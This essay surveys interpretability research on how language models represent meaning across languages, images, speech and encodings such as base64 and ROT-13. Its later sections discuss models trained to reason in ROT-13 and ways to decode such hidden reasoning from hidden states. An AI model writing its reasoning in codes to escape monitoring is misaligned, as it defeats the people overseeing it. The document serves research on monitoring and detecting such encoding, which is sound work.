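Two years before Ng published his hypothesis, researchers were looking for a common internal format in multilingual models. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Llama 2 passes through English when it translates from French into Chinese. English made up 89.7% of the model's training data and Chinese 0.13%, which was still 2.6 billion tokens.

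A typical prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations and ends with "fleur" and an opening quotation mark. The correct next token is 花, the Chinese word for "flower". The researchers picked 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so the logit lens could give a probability for both words at every layer. This is what it shows in the largest version of Llama 2:

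| Layers | Reading |
|---|---|
| 1–40 | no clear word; the 32,000 tokens are almost equally likely |
| 41–70 | mainly the English word |
| 71–80 | mainly the Chinese word |

English also came first when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence, which involves no translation. When it only had to repeat a Chinese word, the Chinese and English words appeared at about the same time, but with German, French and Russian words, English still came first. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the tokenizer explains the difference, because all the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French and 13% of the Russian ones.

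### What an English reading can't settle

Wendler and colleagues conclude that the middle layers of Llama 2 work with concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They don't conclude that the model translates everything into English. They measured how much of a hidden state lies in the directions that the logit lens reads. Up to layer 70, this amount was only about a fifth of the level for a typical token vector. The rest of the hidden state can hold the context, the target language and anything else that later layers need.

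A small example shows how the lens can read English from a state that isn't in any language. Suppose a hidden state has three coordinates. The first measures how strongly it stands for a flower, the second is positive for English and negative for Chinese, and the third holds context that the lens can't read. The state is (5, 0, 10), so it is neutral between the languages. The token "flower" has the vector (1, 1, 0) and 花 has (0.6, −1, 0), because training on mostly English text has tied the concept more closely to the English word. The lens multiplies the coordinates and adds up the results:

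"flower": 5 × 1 + 0 × 1 + 10 × 0 = 5

花: 5 × 0.6 + 0 × (−1) + 10 × 0 = 3

A difference of 2 between the scores makes "flower" e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as 花. If a late layer then changes the second coordinate to −3, the scores become 2 and 6, and 花 becomes more likely than "flower".

The lens can therefore show the layer where a word becomes readable, but not whether the model is representing an English word or a neutral concept whose nearest word is English. It can also miss information, as with the third coordinate.

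### The case for English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models make their main choices in an internal representation closest to English. They had four large open models write whole sentences and used the logit lens to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared before the word itself. In a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the English appeared first for "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun), but not for small grammatical words such as "du" and "le".

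The share of words that passed through English in this way varied a lot between models. In Mandarin, it was 71% for Gemma 2 27B, 69% for Mixtral 8x22B, 55% for Llama 3.1 70B and 41% for Aya 23 35B, a model trained on 23 languages.

These readings have the weakness just described, so the steering experiment is more important. For each of 72 topic words, such as "animal", Schut and colleagues used example sentences to calculate a direction in the model's hidden states, then added it to those states while the model was writing. Directions calculated from English sentences worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. They argue that if the model used a universal format, the language the direction came from should make no difference.

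Alternatively, a model that is best at English may represent English sentences most cleanly, so they give a more accurate estimate of a neutral direction. Other results in the same paper fit this explanation. Directions for the same topic from different languages were fairly similar, and blending the hidden states for "capital of Canada" in English and Dutch mainly changed the language of the answer, without reducing accuracy much.

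### Moving the concept without the language

Activation patching can separate what a model is going to write from the language it will write it in. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, gave Llama 2 7B one prompt that translates "book" from German into Italian and another that translates "lemon" from French into Chinese. At one layer at a time, they copied the hidden state at the last position of the first prompt into the second. The answer depended on the layer:

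| Layer of the patch | Answer | Replaced by the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese | nothing that matters yet |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian | the language |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian | the language and the concept |

In these prompts, the last position holds the output language several layers before it holds the concept. Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual questions that found the reverse order. But the middle row is hard to explain if the model stores "Italian lemon" as one inseparable item.

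The model could still have a separate translator for each pair of languages. With ten languages, that would take 90 translators, compared with ten output decoders if all of them start from a shared concept. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for one concept over prompts with five different input languages: German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. They then inserted the average into the French–Chinese prompt, at the word to be translated. If each state is the sum of a concept and a language, the average is:

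average state = concept + average of the five language parts

Averaging a concept's representations across languages preserves the concept. The average made the correct Chinese word more likely, whereas it should have been unusable for translating between a particular pair of languages if concept and language were entangled. Five other models, including Llama 2 70B, gave the same result.

This is strong evidence against a separate translator for each pair, at least for simple nouns. But it doesn't show whether the model uses English or a neutral format. If the model had turned all five words into English "book", the average would have worked just as well.

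### One question in three languages

Anthropic's researchers studied a larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in a 2025 article in the company's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced which features led to the answer. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. Only ten of them were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three languages, so the computations were similar but not identical.

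The researchers then changed one set of features at a time. When they suppressed the features for "opposite" and switched on features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. When they replaced the features that track the language, the model gave the same answer in another language. These swaps are more direct evidence of a shared computation than any similarity score, although the synonym swap needed six times the features' normal strength.

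To see how general this is, the researchers took paragraphs on many subjects and their French and Chinese translations. For each pair of versions, they measured overlap as the number of features active in both divided by the number active in at least one. Translations shared many more features than unrelated paragraphs did in the middle layers, but not at the beginning or end of the model. The overlap between translations was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for languages with different scripts.

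However, the multilingual features for "large" often had a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its French or Chinese equivalents, which relied more on additional features for their own language. The researchers describe this as a "multilingual representation in which English is the default output."

### Models that never learned English

Changing the training data is the best way to find out whether a shared format needs English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on five languages, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text. They also trained one model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English.

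Each feature received a score for how evenly its activity was spread over the languages, from 0 if it was active in only one language to 1 if it was equally active in all of them. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The model without English had the same pattern, with its peak at layers 5 and 6, so a shared format doesn't require English. It may require a deeper model, because a four-layer model didn't show the pattern.

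Training data affects which language the shared format resembles. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) compared models with different main languages. When Llama 3 read Chinese text, its middle layers looked English in the logit lens. When the mainly Chinese model Baichuan 2 read English text, its middle layers looked Chinese. BLOOM, whose training data was more balanced, showed no clear language, and the lens mostly gave symbols with no obvious meaning. BLOOM's middle layers still represented translations of the same sentence more similarly than unrelated sentences. *LinguaMap* (2026) also found a lasting English bias in a Qwen model but none in BLOOM.

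Newer work suggests that English is a fallback that appears before the model has selected its output language. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) used the logit lens to track translations from English into other languages. For Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, the total probability of English function words (such as "the" and "of") rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. For Russian, the probability of Cyrillic letters stayed at or below 10% until layer 23, then rose to 97% by layer 33. Patching gave much the same results.

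*Language Defaults Before Content* describes the fallback as favouring other common Latin-script languages as well as English, so it also concerns the alphabet. Harrasse and colleagues mention work by Saji and colleagues (2025) on romanisation, which spells words from other scripts in Latin letters. If a model used romanised words internally, they would be another spelling of the same words, as base64 is, rather than English or pure concepts.

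These results favour a shared format that is biased towards the main training language. The evidence for literal translation into English comes mostly from the logit lens, which can't prove it, and the models without a dominant language are evidence against it.

### Arithmetic, code and who sold the cake

Wu and colleagues extended the comparison to inputs that aren't human languages. They call the shared format a semantic hub, after a theory in neuroscience that one region of the brain combines meanings from sight, hearing and language. For each type of input, they checked whether matching pairs were more similar than mismatched ones, rather than relying on high similarity scores alone. Maunder's base64 sentence lacked this control.

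The model represented "5+3" and "five plus three" similarly, as expected, because the individual symbols and words already have similar vectors. It also represented "5+3" more like "two plus six" than like sums with a different total, so it had at least partly computed the answer.

Another test avoids a problem with Ng's 64 sentences, whose translations could be matched by recognising the subject alone. Wu and colleagues paired sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a logical notation that records who sold what to whom. They made a mismatched version by swapping the two names in the notation, which kept the same words but reversed the sale. Llama's middle layers placed the sentence closer to the correct notation. BLOOM did little better than chance, so even a model that matches translations may not represent this much detail.

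They also intervened with English words while the models processed other kinds of input:

- Llama was completing sums such as "4=1+3". Adding a direction made from English number words led it to write 2 instead of 3 and then add "+1" to make the sum correct. At the best setting, this worked in more than 90% of 846 cases.
- In Python, `range(end)` counts up to a limit, and `range(0, end)` does the same with an explicit start. Adding the difference between the words "start" and "end" made Llama 2 write the longer form in up to 67% of 159 cases.
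- An image model looked at a picture of two colours. Replacing the hidden states for one of them with the direction for a third colour's name made the model report the new colour and still name the other one correctly, in more than 80% of 48 cases at the best layer.

The sums are the most convincing case. Simply pushing the model to write "2" would explain the changed digit but not the "+1" that followed, so the model must have used the changed number in the rest of its calculation.

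### Image patches that read as words

Developers can connect images to a language model fairly easily, even though images contain no words. A vision network turns each small patch of an image into a vector, and a small trained component called a projector converts that vector into an input for the language model. The language model can stay unchanged.

In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) developed a way to interpret these image tokens. They ran nearly three million image captions through the language model, stored the hidden states of the words, and found the stored states closest to each image token. A patch of a church tower, for example, matched the word "clocks" in "large tower with clocks". GPT-5 judged an average of 68% of the image tokens across 15 models to be interpretable with this method, compared with 24% using the logit lens.

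An image of written text shows why the difference is so large. On a patch where LatentLens gives "couch", the logit lens gives "es" or "potato", which are plausible continuations ("couches" and "couch potato"). The logit lens gives predictions of the next token, while LatentLens describes the content of the current one. Comparing the hidden states of an encoded question with those of plain sentences would avoid the same problem.

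In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced poor results from such comparisons in three models to a few stored states that were the nearest match for most image tokens, regardless of what the image showed. Rescaling each coordinate by its average and spread removed the problem, much as centring corrects raw cosine scores.

Even before the language model had processed them, the image tokens were closest to text representations from its middle layers, often layers 8 to 16. The projector, trained on captions, had apparently learned to produce something close to finished meanings. Base64 has no projector, so the model's own early layers would have to produce those meanings. The image results therefore show that the middle layers can accept unusual input, but not that the early layers can translate it. Krojer and colleagues also didn't study whether the meanings they found in the image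 tokens affect the model's answers.

### Speech that turns into text

Speech models are a closer comparison because the language model has to recognise the words itself. A recording enters as a series of sound tokens, and a spoken word can take up several of them, with no fixed position where the word becomes recognisable. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) studied models that were trained on sentences that switch between speech and text, but were never trained to transcribe speech.

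In a 28-layer model built on Llama 3.2 3B, the logit lens showed mostly sound tokens up to about layer 2, mostly text tokens up to about layer 25, and sound tokens again at the end. For 62% of the spoken words, the correct written word was among the lens's top ten at some layer and position. Counting a match at any layer is generous, but other words of similar frequency scored far lower. A trained classifier recovered 88% of the spoken words. After a recording of "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the lens also showed "London", although the word was not in the recording.

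Sternberg and colleagues trained further versions to find out what this ability depends on. The last column gives the share of spoken words that the logit lens recovered:

| Started from a text model? | Mixed speech and text in training data | Words recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | none | 3.8% |
| Yes | one third | 48.8% |
| Yes | two thirds | 49.1% |
| Yes | five sixths | 2.7% |
| No | one third | 2.2% |

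Neither a text model nor mixed data was enough alone. The collapse at five sixths is puzzling, and perhaps the model also needs enough unmixed speech and text. Still, training on a lot of speech and text did not by itself lead the model to connect the two.

If base64 works like speech, tutorials that print a text next to its encoding would matter far more than the much larger amount of base64 that appears without its decoded text. Researchers could test this by training small models with and without those tutorials.

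### Text that only models can read

Models can read other kinds of writing besides base64 that people can't. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, asked models to compress documents without keeping them readable for people. The resulting style, which they call BabelTele, mixes abbreviations, emojis, logical symbols and words from several languages. They report that it preserved 99.5% of the meaning at 27.9% of the original length.

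BabelTele is also far less predictable to a model than ordinary text. Llama 3 8B's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between at each step, was 9.6 on the original passages and 176.6 on the compressed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered most questions correctly from the compressed passages, while university students did noticeably worse with them than with the originals. Text can therefore be very improbable and still be easy for a model to use.

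Models could also read text compressed by other models, though not equally well. On one set of questions, DeepSeek's accuracy was 94.4% with the original text, 90.2% with text compressed by GPT-5.4 and 69.6% with text compressed by Kimi. Some models compress much more than others, which probably explains part of this gap.

The comparison with base64 is limited because an emoji or a Chinese word in BabelTele has a meaning that the model learned from ordinary text, while the pieces of a base64 string mean nothing until the model has decoded them. Zhu and colleagues also tested only behaviour, and the models could reason before answering, so the results don't show that models map BabelTele to a shared internal state in a single pass.

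### How far base64 fits the pattern

The middle layers of a language model can evidently work with the same content whether it arrives as French, a sum, an image or speech. This makes the central part of Ng's account plausible. If the early layers can recover the words of an encoded question, the model probably doesn't need any special machinery to answer it. It is uncertain whether the early layers can recover those words.

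Human languages make this step much easier. "Fleur" has the same spelling wherever it appears, and Llama 2 was trained on billions of tokens even of its minor languages. A base64-encoded word has to be spelled out first, and its spelling changes with its offset. Arabic poses a mild version of this difficulty. In the models that Harrasse and colleagues trained, the tokenizer often cut Arabic words into small fragments, though these contained whole letters, which base64 tokens often don't. The layers up to layer 3 of 12 put the fragments back together, and the researchers think this partly explains the models' weaker Arabic.

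The logit lens gave blank readings as Gemma 2 9B encoded words in base64, but that doesn't rule out a shared state. The lens also showed no language in BLOOM and did not reveal most of what the image tokens represented.

Patching would be a better test. A researcher could repeat the experiment by Dumas and colleagues, replacing the German word for "book" with `Ym9vaw==`, its English form in base64. They would copy the hidden states from the end of this string into the French–Chinese prompt in place of those for "lemon". If the model then wrote the Chinese word for "book", it would have converted the encoded word into a form that it also uses for French. The researcher could then average the states for `Ym9vaw==`, `IGJvb2s=` and `ICBib29r`, which encode "book" at the three offsets. If this average worked as well as the average over five languages did, the offset would no longer matter at that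 point in the network.

The result might well differ between words. A model could correctly decode both "book" and a rare surname when asked for the plain text, but process only "book" the way it processes French or Chinese.

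## Answering and reasoning in encoded text

A model that has worked out the answer to an encoded question may still have to write it in base64. In Ng's example, the reply ends with `IFBhcmlzLg==`, which encodes " Paris.", including the leading space and the full stop.

### Writing " Paris." in base64

The twelve characters form three groups:

| Group | Encodes | What the model has to know |
|---|---|---|
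| `IFBh` | space, P, a | the answer and how its spelling begins |
| `cmlz` | r, i, s | the rest of the spelling, and that "Pa" is already written |
| `Lg==` | full stop | that the text ends here |

The `I` depends only on the space, but the `F` also contains the first four bits of the P. For " London", the model would have to write `IE`. " Rome" would also begin with `IF`, because P and R share their first four bits, and would first differ at the third character (`IFJv`). Tokens often cover several characters. If the next token is `IFB` or `IFBh`, the model has to choose an answer, find its spelling and convert the first letters in a single pass through its layers.

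The `g` near the end also depends on what comes next. If another sentence followed, the encoding of the full stop and the space after it would begin with `Li`. Once the model has written `Lg`, it has to either stop or start a new line.

The model also has to keep the offset right from token to token. "The capital of France is" has 24 characters and fills eight groups exactly, so the next group opens with the space, and "Paris" starts one byte into it. If the model instead used `UGFyaXMu`, the encoding of "Paris." at the start of a text, its reply would end with "isParis." A stray character does more damage. For example, adding an `I` in front of `UGFyaXMu` makes it decode to "!A" followed by bytes that aren't English text.

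Readers can often repair such damage from context, as Claude did with the missing Q, but a program decodes exactly what the model wrote. This may partly explain why most models in *Base64Bench* decoded better than they encoded.

### One year after George Washington's birth

*My benchmark for large language models* (Carlini, 2024), a collection of nearly 100 tests based on Carlini's own conversations with chatbots, includes an early test of both reading and answering a question in base64. The model receives the encoded question "What is one year after When president george washington born?" [sic] and has to reply entirely in base64. A program then decodes the reply and checks for "1733", since Washington was born in 1732.

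This question is harder to answer by guessing than the one about France. A model that recognised only "george washington" and "born" would probably answer 1732, which is `MTczMg==` in base64. The correct reply, `MTczMw==`, differs by one character.

Four recorded runs of five attempts each contain no correct reply, but they failed in different ways. In one run, the model ignored the instruction and explained itself in English, which was an automatic failure but showed how it had read the question. In one attempt, it misread the string as "How many letters are in the English alphabet?" It correctly answered that question with 26, but encoded the number as `MWY=`, which decodes to "1f". The correct encoding, `MjY=`, differs by one character.

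The model misread the question differently in each of the other four attempts. Four of its five versions begin with "What is", like the real question, and four mention base64, which appeared in the instructions but not in the encoded string. The model seems to have recognised the opening and filled in the rest from the prompt, much as GPT-4 did with unfamiliar Caesar shifts. It also gave `Zm9v` as the encoding of "base64", but `Zm9v` encodes "foo", a stock example in programming.

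In another run, the model replied in valid base64 that decodes to nonsense, such as "Evernor at with device when because is free to the player fight." All five replies began with `RXZl`, which encodes "Eve". The model can evidently write English words in base64 without having an answer to encode. Google's Gemini Pro picked up some words from the question but little else. One of its replies decodes to "Water sounds like water on the washington when they are washing importantly?"

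A further run shows more skill. The model mostly rewrote the question instead of answering it, for example as "Hello is nee fater when President george washington borg?" It wasn't simply copying characters, because it wrote "President" at offsets that the question doesn't use:

| Where "President" appears | Offset | Base64 (with shared characters) |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 1 | `FByZXNpZGVudC` |
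| One reply | 0 | `UHJlc2lkZW50` |
| Another reply | 2 | `BQcmVzaWRlbnQ` |

In another attempt, the model repeated the question and added "In it is one year after when President george washington born", but didn't give the year. Every word it reused is at a new offset and spelled correctly. It could therefore recognise these words in one base64 spelling and write them in another. It could have done this with memorised spellings of common words, but it must have had some way of connecting the different spellings of each word.

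### What newer models can do

The parts of Carlini's task now look easy for strong models. GPT-5 got every base64 item right in the tests by Gross and colleagues, including those that gave only a definition of the word to encode. The models tested by Tailor and colleagues read nearly every short base64 message when they could reason first. Such models should be able to handle an eight-character reply containing a year.

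These results don't show whether a model could do the whole task without writing out its reasoning. Nobody appears to have published results of Carlini's test on 2026 models with reasoning switched off.

An informal test from April 2026 has the same limitation. Sweigart (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, sent several chatbots a ROT-13 message asking whether they understood it and, if so, to call him Christopher. OpenAI's Instant 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and a DeepSeek model all replied in English and used the name. (Anthropic's safety filters stopped the chat with Claude Opus 4.6.)

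Sweigart concludes that even "instant" models can read the cipher. But DeepSeek's model spent 21 seconds writing out the decoding. It worked out the first letter by arithmetic (P is letter 16, and 16 + 13 = 29, which wraps around to 3, or C), then listed most of the other letter pairs without calculating them. OpenAI's model also showed some reasoning before answering. The test shows that these models can understand an encoded request, but they could use readable intermediate text and they replied in English.

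### A model trained to reason in ROT-13

In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Ching Fang and Samuel Marks trained an open model to write its reasoning in ROT-13 and its final answer in English. They then searched the model's hidden states for the English words that the ROT-13 text encoded.

They first tried prompting alone, telling models to reason only in ROT-13. Some prompts included a table of letter pairs and an example. Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models couldn't produce legible ROT-13 reasoning, even about the capital of Hawaii. Claude 3.5 Haiku could, but its weights aren't public. DeepSeek-R1 failed even though it had decoded most of the ROT-13 texts in *CipherBank*.

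Fang and Marks therefore fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a reasoning model with 80 layers. To make 85,500 training examples, they collected the model's responses to prompts from real chatbot users and used a program to convert the reasoning in each response to ROT-13. They trained with LoRA, a method that adds a small, restricted correction to a model's weights. They left the unembedding matrix unchanged, so the logit lens decoded hidden states with the same matrix as in the original model.

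The test had 50 questions with two intermediate steps. One was about the capital of the home state of the first American woman in space. To answer Sacramento, the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California. The model answered 72% of the questions correctly. It named the right person in its encoded reasoning in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%, counting near misses in spelling. Typos were common but didn't seem to affect the answers.

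The 72% score is hard to interpret because there is no score for the original model reasoning in English. The answer key also contains mistakes, so the trained model may have lost marks for correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 45 of the questions, and the key lists Ralph Bunche's birthplace as Georgia instead of Michigan and Ken Kesey's as Oregon instead of Colorado. Still, the trained model could clearly carry out several steps of reasoning in ROT-13.

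### English words behind the code

For each word in the encoded reasoning, the researchers measured the probability the logit lens gave to its English translation just before the model completed the word. The probability was low at layer 40, peaked around layer 58, and then fell in the layers closer to the output.

One question was about the US president in 1905. Where the model wrote in ROT-13 that it should find out who the president was, the lens gave "who ese who else oli president" at layer 40. At layer 60, it gave "figure find q out who was president", which is almost a translation of the ROT-13 text.

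When the model encodes a long word, it seems to start with the whole English word and then keep track of the part it still has to write. While it was writing the ROT-13 for "Sacramento" (`Fnpenzragb`), the lens gave "Sacramento" at some positions and "ment" or "o" at others. Gross and colleagues saw a similar shortening when Llama wrote "water" in Leetspeak, though there it happened from layer to layer.

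To reconstruct whole transcripts, Fang and Marks took the lens's most likely token at every position and dropped repeated words. A small Llama model turned the result into readable paragraphs without seeing the original. A larger one then compared each paragraph with the real reasoning and scored their similarity from 0 to 10. Transcripts from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging over layers 54 to 62 hardly helped, but keeping only the lens's highest-confidence tokens improved the scores significantly.

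The reconstructions recovered much of the reasoning, but they weren't exact. For the question about the 2009 secretary of state, the lens repeatedly gave "Cond", although the model's written reasoning mentioned only Hillary Clinton. Condoleezza Rice held the post until January 2009, so the lens may have picked up a candidate answer that the model represented internally but never wrote down. The rewriting model turned "Cond" into a statement that Rice was the secretary of state. In the transcript about Sally Ride, it added that she was born in 1951. This is correct but wasn't in the original, so a fluent reconstruction can contain facts that came from the rewriting model.

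The researchers also compared encoded text with plain text directly. They recorded the hidden state for the name of a person or state, such as "Sally Ride", in plain English and subtracted the hidden states for random words. They measured the result's cosine similarity to the hidden states during the encoded reasoning. The similarity peaked where the ROT-13 text mentioned that name, and it was higher than for randomly chosen concepts. The difference was greatest around layer 20, a quarter of the way through the model.

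This comparison has the controls that Maunder's base64 sentence lacked, so it is good evidence that this model represents a name in ROT-13 partly the same way it represents that name in English.

### Evidence for late conversion

English words become readable in the later layers and then fade before the output, which would be hard to explain if the model did all its reasoning in ROT-13. The simplest explanation is that the model chooses an English word, or a concept closest to that word, and converts it into code over roughly the last 20 layers. The largest Llama 2, which also has 80 layers, behaved similarly when it translated into Chinese. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng, posting as dnhkng, also says that models commit to an output format at the end of the network.

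The training method may have favoured this result. Fang and Marks point out that they trained the model with a restricted update, on encoded versions of its own English reasoning. The easiest way to learn from such examples may be to keep the existing reasoning and convert it to the code at the end. Original training can change all of a model's weights, so a model that learns a code at that stage might arrive at a different solution.

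The lens results are also only correlations. A researcher could replace the direction for "California" with the one for "Texas" at layer 58. If the model then wrote `Grknf` instead of `Pnyvsbeavn`, that would show that it uses the English word to produce the encoded one.

### Why base64 is a harder case

ROT-13 is about the easiest code to convert an answer into in the last layers, because each letter can be converted independently of its neighbours and "Paris" is always `Cnevf`. For base64, the last layers would also need the word's offset within the three-byte groups, and often the character after the word. In `UGFyaXMu` ("Paris."), the last group combines "is" with the full stop, so the model can't finish the word before choosing the punctuation, as it can in ROT-13.

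Long reasoning makes this worse. If a model leaves out a letter in ROT-13, it misspells only one word, but leaving out a character in base64 misaligns everything after it until the model starts a new string or makes another mistake that happens to restore the grouping.

The direct evidence from base64 is also less encouraging, since the logit lens never showed the plain word while Gemma 2 9B was encoding it. But Gemma may have memorised the encodings of those common words. Putting Carlini's question to an open model that can answer it would be more informative. If the lens showed "1733" in the later layers before the model wrote `MTcz`, that would be the base64 equivalent of the ROT-13 result.

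### Understanding a code and thinking in it

Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026), in *All Code, No Thought*, found that models are worse at reasoning in enciphered text than at translating it. When a model translates a coded text, it can use the English it has already written. When it reasons in code, its earlier steps are available only in code, so it has to decode them, work out the next step and encode part of that step.

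Research on human languages separates understanding a question from reasoning about it more cleanly. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-4B mathematical problems in English and varied the language of its reasoning. These are the results for problems of medium difficulty:

| Language of the reasoning | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| English | 53.6% |
| Other languages with a lot of training data (average) | 44.5% |
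| Languages with little training data (average) | 2.0% |

The questions were in English in all three rows, so a failure to understand them can't explain the differences. The model may write the rarer languages too poorly to express the steps properly, but a model reasoning in an unfamiliar code would have the same problem.

Larger models have similar difficulties. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Models Reason in Your Language* that even the most advanced reasoning models they tested often switched back to English or produced fragmented reasoning in other languages. Prompts that pushed the models to stay in the user's language made their answers less accurate. After further training on just 100 examples, the models stayed in the user's language more often, but their answers were still less accurate.

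For base64, there is only an informal observation from a reader of *Base64Bench*, who noticed that models make many more spelling mistakes when they do other tasks in base64, although they almost never misspell words in ordinary text. The reader suggests that writing base64 may take over whatever the model normally uses for spelling, in which case other abilities shouldn't suffer. Or it may use up a more general working memory, in which case the model should also reason less well. To test these explanations, one could give a model the same problems in plain English, ask for worked solutions in English or in base64, and count misspelled words separately from wrong steps.
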